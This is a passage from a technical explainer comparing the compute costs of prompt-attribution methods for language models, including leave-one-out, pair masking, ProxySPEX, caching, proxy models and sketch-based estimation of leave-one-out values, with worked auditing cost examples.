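| All combinations | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{150}$ | Joint effects with the fixed background |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 21 | 101 | 501 | Facts that appear more than once |
| Masking each segment and each pair | 56 | 211 | 5,051 | 125,251 | Facts that appear three or more times |
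| Linear fit, 32 masks | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | Joint effects, often-repeated facts, weak segments |
| ProxySPEX | 66–266 | 173–692 | 1,329–5,315 | 8,966–35,863 | Joint effects among segments that are weak individually |

Leave-one-out takes the fewest model calls to test every segment of a short prompt. Masking pairs as well would find the two adjectives that leave-one-out misses in the "boring and disappointing" example, but it would also miss them if a third adjective expressed the same judgment.

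For 100 segments, masking all pairs takes about as many model calls as ProxySPEX at its largest budget. Masking pairs keeps at least 98 segments in every call, so the text stays close to natural and the effect of each pair is exact. ProxySPEX masks about half of the segments in each call and estimates effects from many such texts, but it can find joint effects of three or more segments.

With too few model calls, a sophisticated method can do worse than a simple one. SPEX needs about 20,000 calls to find interactions among up to five of 100 segments. When Butler and colleagues gave every method $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ segments and compared how well each chose influential segments, SPEX beat the linear fit only on the film reviews. Older methods that list every possible interaction are impractical at 100 segments, because there are 75 million sets of exactly five. Butler and colleagues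 put the practical limit of one such method at about 20 segments.

For ten segments, however, there is little reason to approximate. ProxySPEX would save at most about 960 calls, and the exact calculation cannot miss an interaction. Zhang and colleagues mention another method, the Sparse Möbius Transform, which needs a number of calls that grows as $nK\log n$ when only $K$ interactions are salient. With 100 salient interactions, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 3,300 calls for ten words, compared with 1,024 for the exact method, and about 8,600 for twenty words, compared with about a million. Approximation therefore becomes worthwhile somewhere between ten and twenty segments.

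ProxySPEX's rule also depends on how many interactions matter. Butler and colleagues base it loosely on results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero components from few measurements. The number of measurements needed grows with the number of non-zero components and with the logarithm of the number of possible components. Butler and colleagues assume that the number of interactions that matter grows in proportion to the length of the text, which gives $n \log n$. If the same few interactions were enough for a text of any length, the budget would only have to grow with $\log n$. Going from 100 to 500 segments would then require about a third more calls instead of almost seven times as many.

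ProxySPEX needs only a tenth of the calls that SPEX does, but it also has to train its trees. As a result, it was only about three times as fast as SPEX overall in Butler and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, and about five times as fast with CLIP, a larger model for images and text. With a large language model, the calls would take up most of the time, so the speed-up should be closer to tenfold.

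### Masking paragraphs first

An analyst can save many calls by masking large pieces first. Suppose a prompt has ten paragraphs, each with ten sentences of 20 words. Masking each word in turn takes 2,001 calls, including one for the full prompt. If she instead masks the ten paragraphs, then the 20 sentences in the two most important paragraphs, and finally the 60 words in the three most important sentences, she needs 91 calls, again including one for the full prompt.

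She may discard important segments at the first step, such as two paragraphs that contain the same decisive fact, or a paragraph in which one sentence raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Masking pairs of paragraphs helps with the first problem and takes only 45 more calls. She can check for both problems with few calls by masking everything she discarded at once. If the score barely changes, the discarded text doesn't matter much as a whole, although effects within it may still cancel out.

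According to Liaw and colleagues, *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) uses this kind of hierarchy to estimate leave-one-out values, along with cached computation and a smaller model in place of the original.

### Reusing computation

As a language model processes a prompt, it stores each position's keys and values so that later positions can attend to them. Masking a segment doesn't affect the positions before it, so the analyst can reuse their stored keys and values and recompute only the rest. The result matches that of a full run, apart from rounding.

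How much caching saves depends on which segments are masked. In leave-one-out, the masked segment is on average in the middle of the prompt, so caching saves about half of the work. With random masks that keep half of the segments, only about one segment on average comes before the first masked one, so caching saves almost nothing within the candidate text. But if 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions come before 200 tokens of candidates, caching the instructions saves about 90% of the work under any mask.

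For an exact analysis, the analyst can arrange the masked states as a tree that branches on whether each segment is kept or masked. States that agree on the first few segments share the computation for them. For ten segments of equal length, the model then processes 2,046 segments instead of 10,240, a fivefold saving. The model still has to process any text after the last candidate segment, such as a question and the answer, 1,024 times. Adding an eleventh segment would still double the work.

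Processing the full prompt once and hiding segments only from the answer would take even less compute. But as the "Lisbon" example showed, later words would already carry information from the hidden segment, so this would not measure the effect of removing that segment.

### A smaller model as a stand-in

A model with 1 billion parameters needs about a seventieth of the computation per token of a model with 70 billion. An analyst could therefore run leave-one-out for 500 sentences on the small model with about as much computation as seven calls to the large one. She could then pick ten sentences and analyse them exactly on the large model, bringing the total to the equivalent of about 1,031 large-model calls.

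The small model should only choose the candidates, not provide the explanation. Lou and colleagues found that pairs of models often share few of their salient interactions, even when predicting the same token. The small model can also choose the wrong candidates. If the large model solves a problem by combining three facts, but the small model can only base its prediction on a name in the text, the small model will rank the name first and may miss the facts.

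The analyst can catch some of these errors by testing the ten sentences for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which takes two more calls to the large model.

### Estimating all leave-one-out values together

Leave-one-out becomes expensive if the segments are the individual tokens of a very long prompt. Liaw and colleagues prove that one can estimate all $n$ leave-one-out values with a number of calls of the order

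$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the accuracy. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so beyond some length the number of calls stops growing with the prompt.

The method uses the partial masking described earlier, in which each segment $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). Backpropagation calculates the slope of the score with respect to every weight at once. A segment's slope would exactly equal its leave-one-out effect if the score changed linearly as the segment faded out. The change is not linear, so the method must also estimate the curvature for every segment.

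Take two segments and suppose that the curved part of the score is $2w_1^2 + 2w_1w_2 - w_2^2$. Removing only the first segment adds 2 to what its slope predicts, and removing only the second subtracts 1. The term $2w_1w_2$ is a joint effect, which leave-one-out values don't include. The coefficients form a matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The method needs only the diagonal entries, 2 and −1, but with 100,000 tokens the full matrix would have ten billion entries. To avoid computing it, the method draws a random direction $g$ and measures how the slopes change in that direction, which gives the product $Ag$. For $g = (1, 1)$, the product is $(3, 0)$. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding entry of $g$ gives the estimates 3 and 0. For $g = (1, -1)$, the product is $(1, 2)$ and the estimates are 1 and −2. The averages are 2 and −1, which equal the diagonal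 entries.

Each of these random measurements is called a sketch. In the example, the joint effect makes a single sketch off by 1, and stronger interactions make the estimates noisier. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers instead of $+1$ and $-1$, which lets them estimate higher-order curvature in the same way. They discard the most extreme estimates for each segment and average the rest. They also estimate which segments have the noisiest results and run the model with each of those removed. If the interactions are limited overall, only a limited number of segments can be very noisy, so the number of calls doesn't depend on $n$.

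The guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that the terms of order $r$ have a combined size of at most $\alpha/4^r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that doesn't grow with prompt length. The error for each segment is then at most $\varepsilon\alpha$.

This guarantee can be loose. For $r = 1$, the assumption is that the slopes have a combined size of at most $\alpha/4$. If one segment has a slope of 8, then $\alpha$ is at least 32, and with $\varepsilon = 1/16$ the guarantee allows an error of 2 for every other segment. An error of 2 in a log-probability corresponds to a factor of more than seven in the probability.

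Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They consider scores with only quadratic terms, as in the matrix example. Each call then reveals little more than the product of $A$ and a chosen vector, and no method that uses only such calls can find all the diagonal entries with substantially fewer calls. A method that inspects the model's internal computations in other ways might do better.

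The constants in the proof are large. They add up to about 19,500 calls for a 99% chance of success with $\varepsilon = 1/16$, the loosest accuracy the proof covers. For any prompt with fewer segments than that, the guaranteed version runs all $n$ leave-one-out calls. The calls for sketches also take more compute. Backpropagation alone roughly triples the compute of a forward pass, and each sketch must also track how the slopes change. With 100,000 segments, the method would need about a fifth as many calls as leave-one-out, so it would save nothing if each of its calls took five times as much compute.

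Proofs often give pessimistic constants, so far fewer sketches may be enough in practice. The test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the twelve news items used eight sketches. The researchers first ranked the items by slope and measured the top one, about the heat-sensitive coating, with an ordinary call. They then sketched the other eleven and repeated this 128 times. The estimates varied less than those of an older sketching method with the same budget. The terms shrank from the first to the fourth order, as stability requires, but the coating item was always present in this measurement.

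That makes eight compute-heavy calls and one ordinary call, compared with 13 ordinary calls for plain leave-one-out. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that brute force may be faster at this size. Even perfect estimates would miss repeated facts, as leave-one-out does, so they wouldn't be enough to find a sufficient set of segments.

### One decision or ten thousand prompts

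Suppose a bank has to explain why a model with 70 billion parameters recommended refusing a loan. The prompt has 100 sentences and about 1,000 tokens, and the bank's hardware can run three scoring calls per second, a plausible rate for a few current GPUs.

An auditor could run leave-one-out, then ProxySPEX at its largest budget, then an exact analysis of the ten sentences that look most important, for a total of 6,440 calls, or about 36 minutes. She could repeat everything with a different masking method and still finish within a morning. An exact analysis of twenty sentences would take four days, which might be acceptable for a court case. Computation is therefore not a good reason to stop at ten segments without checking the others when explaining a single decision.

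Running the same programme on 10,000 prompts would take more than eight months. On their own, exact analyses of ten sentences would take 40 days, leave-one-out for all 100 sentences would take about four days, and a linear fit with 32 masks would take a little over one day.

The auditor could instead run leave-one-out on all the prompts and the full programme on a random sample of 200, which would take five more days. From the sample, she could estimate how often leave-one-out missed an important sentence, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. She still wouldn't know which of the other 9,800 explanations are wrong. This is good enough for describing the model's typical behavior, but not for answering a customer who asks about one particular refusal.

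### Models that return only text

Most of these shortcuts require an open model. With a closed model, the analyst can usually only delete or replace text. If the interface returns no probabilities, she also can't score an existing answer in one pass.

She can estimate the probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives the original answer. This works only if the model answers with some randomness, and long answers also require a rule for when two answers count as the same. With 100 attempts per masked state, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.5, or 0.2 in log-odds. When the true probability is 0.99, the standard error is about 1 in log-odds, and in more than a third of cases all 100 answers would match the original, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

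When an interaction among ten segments is computed exactly, errors of 0.2 in the scores grow to 6.4, which is larger than almost any real effect. The analysis would also require 102,400 generated answers. If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and input costs $2 per million tokens, reading the prompt that many times would cost about $200. With twenty segments, it would cost about $210,000. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each answer, the ten-segment analysis would generate more than 200 million output tokens.

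Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. This is enough for a one-word answer as long as the word stays on the list. If a mask causes the word to drop off the list, the analyst knows only that it is less likely than every token listed.

Testing a given explanation takes far fewer answers from the model than finding one. Measuring both sufficiency and comprehensiveness requires comparing four versions of the prompt, and 100 answers for each version, or 400 in total, are enough for a rough estimate of both as changes in probability rather than log-odds. Finding the segments by running leave-one-out on 100 sentences, with 20 answers for each of the 101 versions of the prompt, takes 2,020 answers. With 20 answers per version, leave-one-out reliably detects only sentences whose removal changes the probability by about 0.3 or more.
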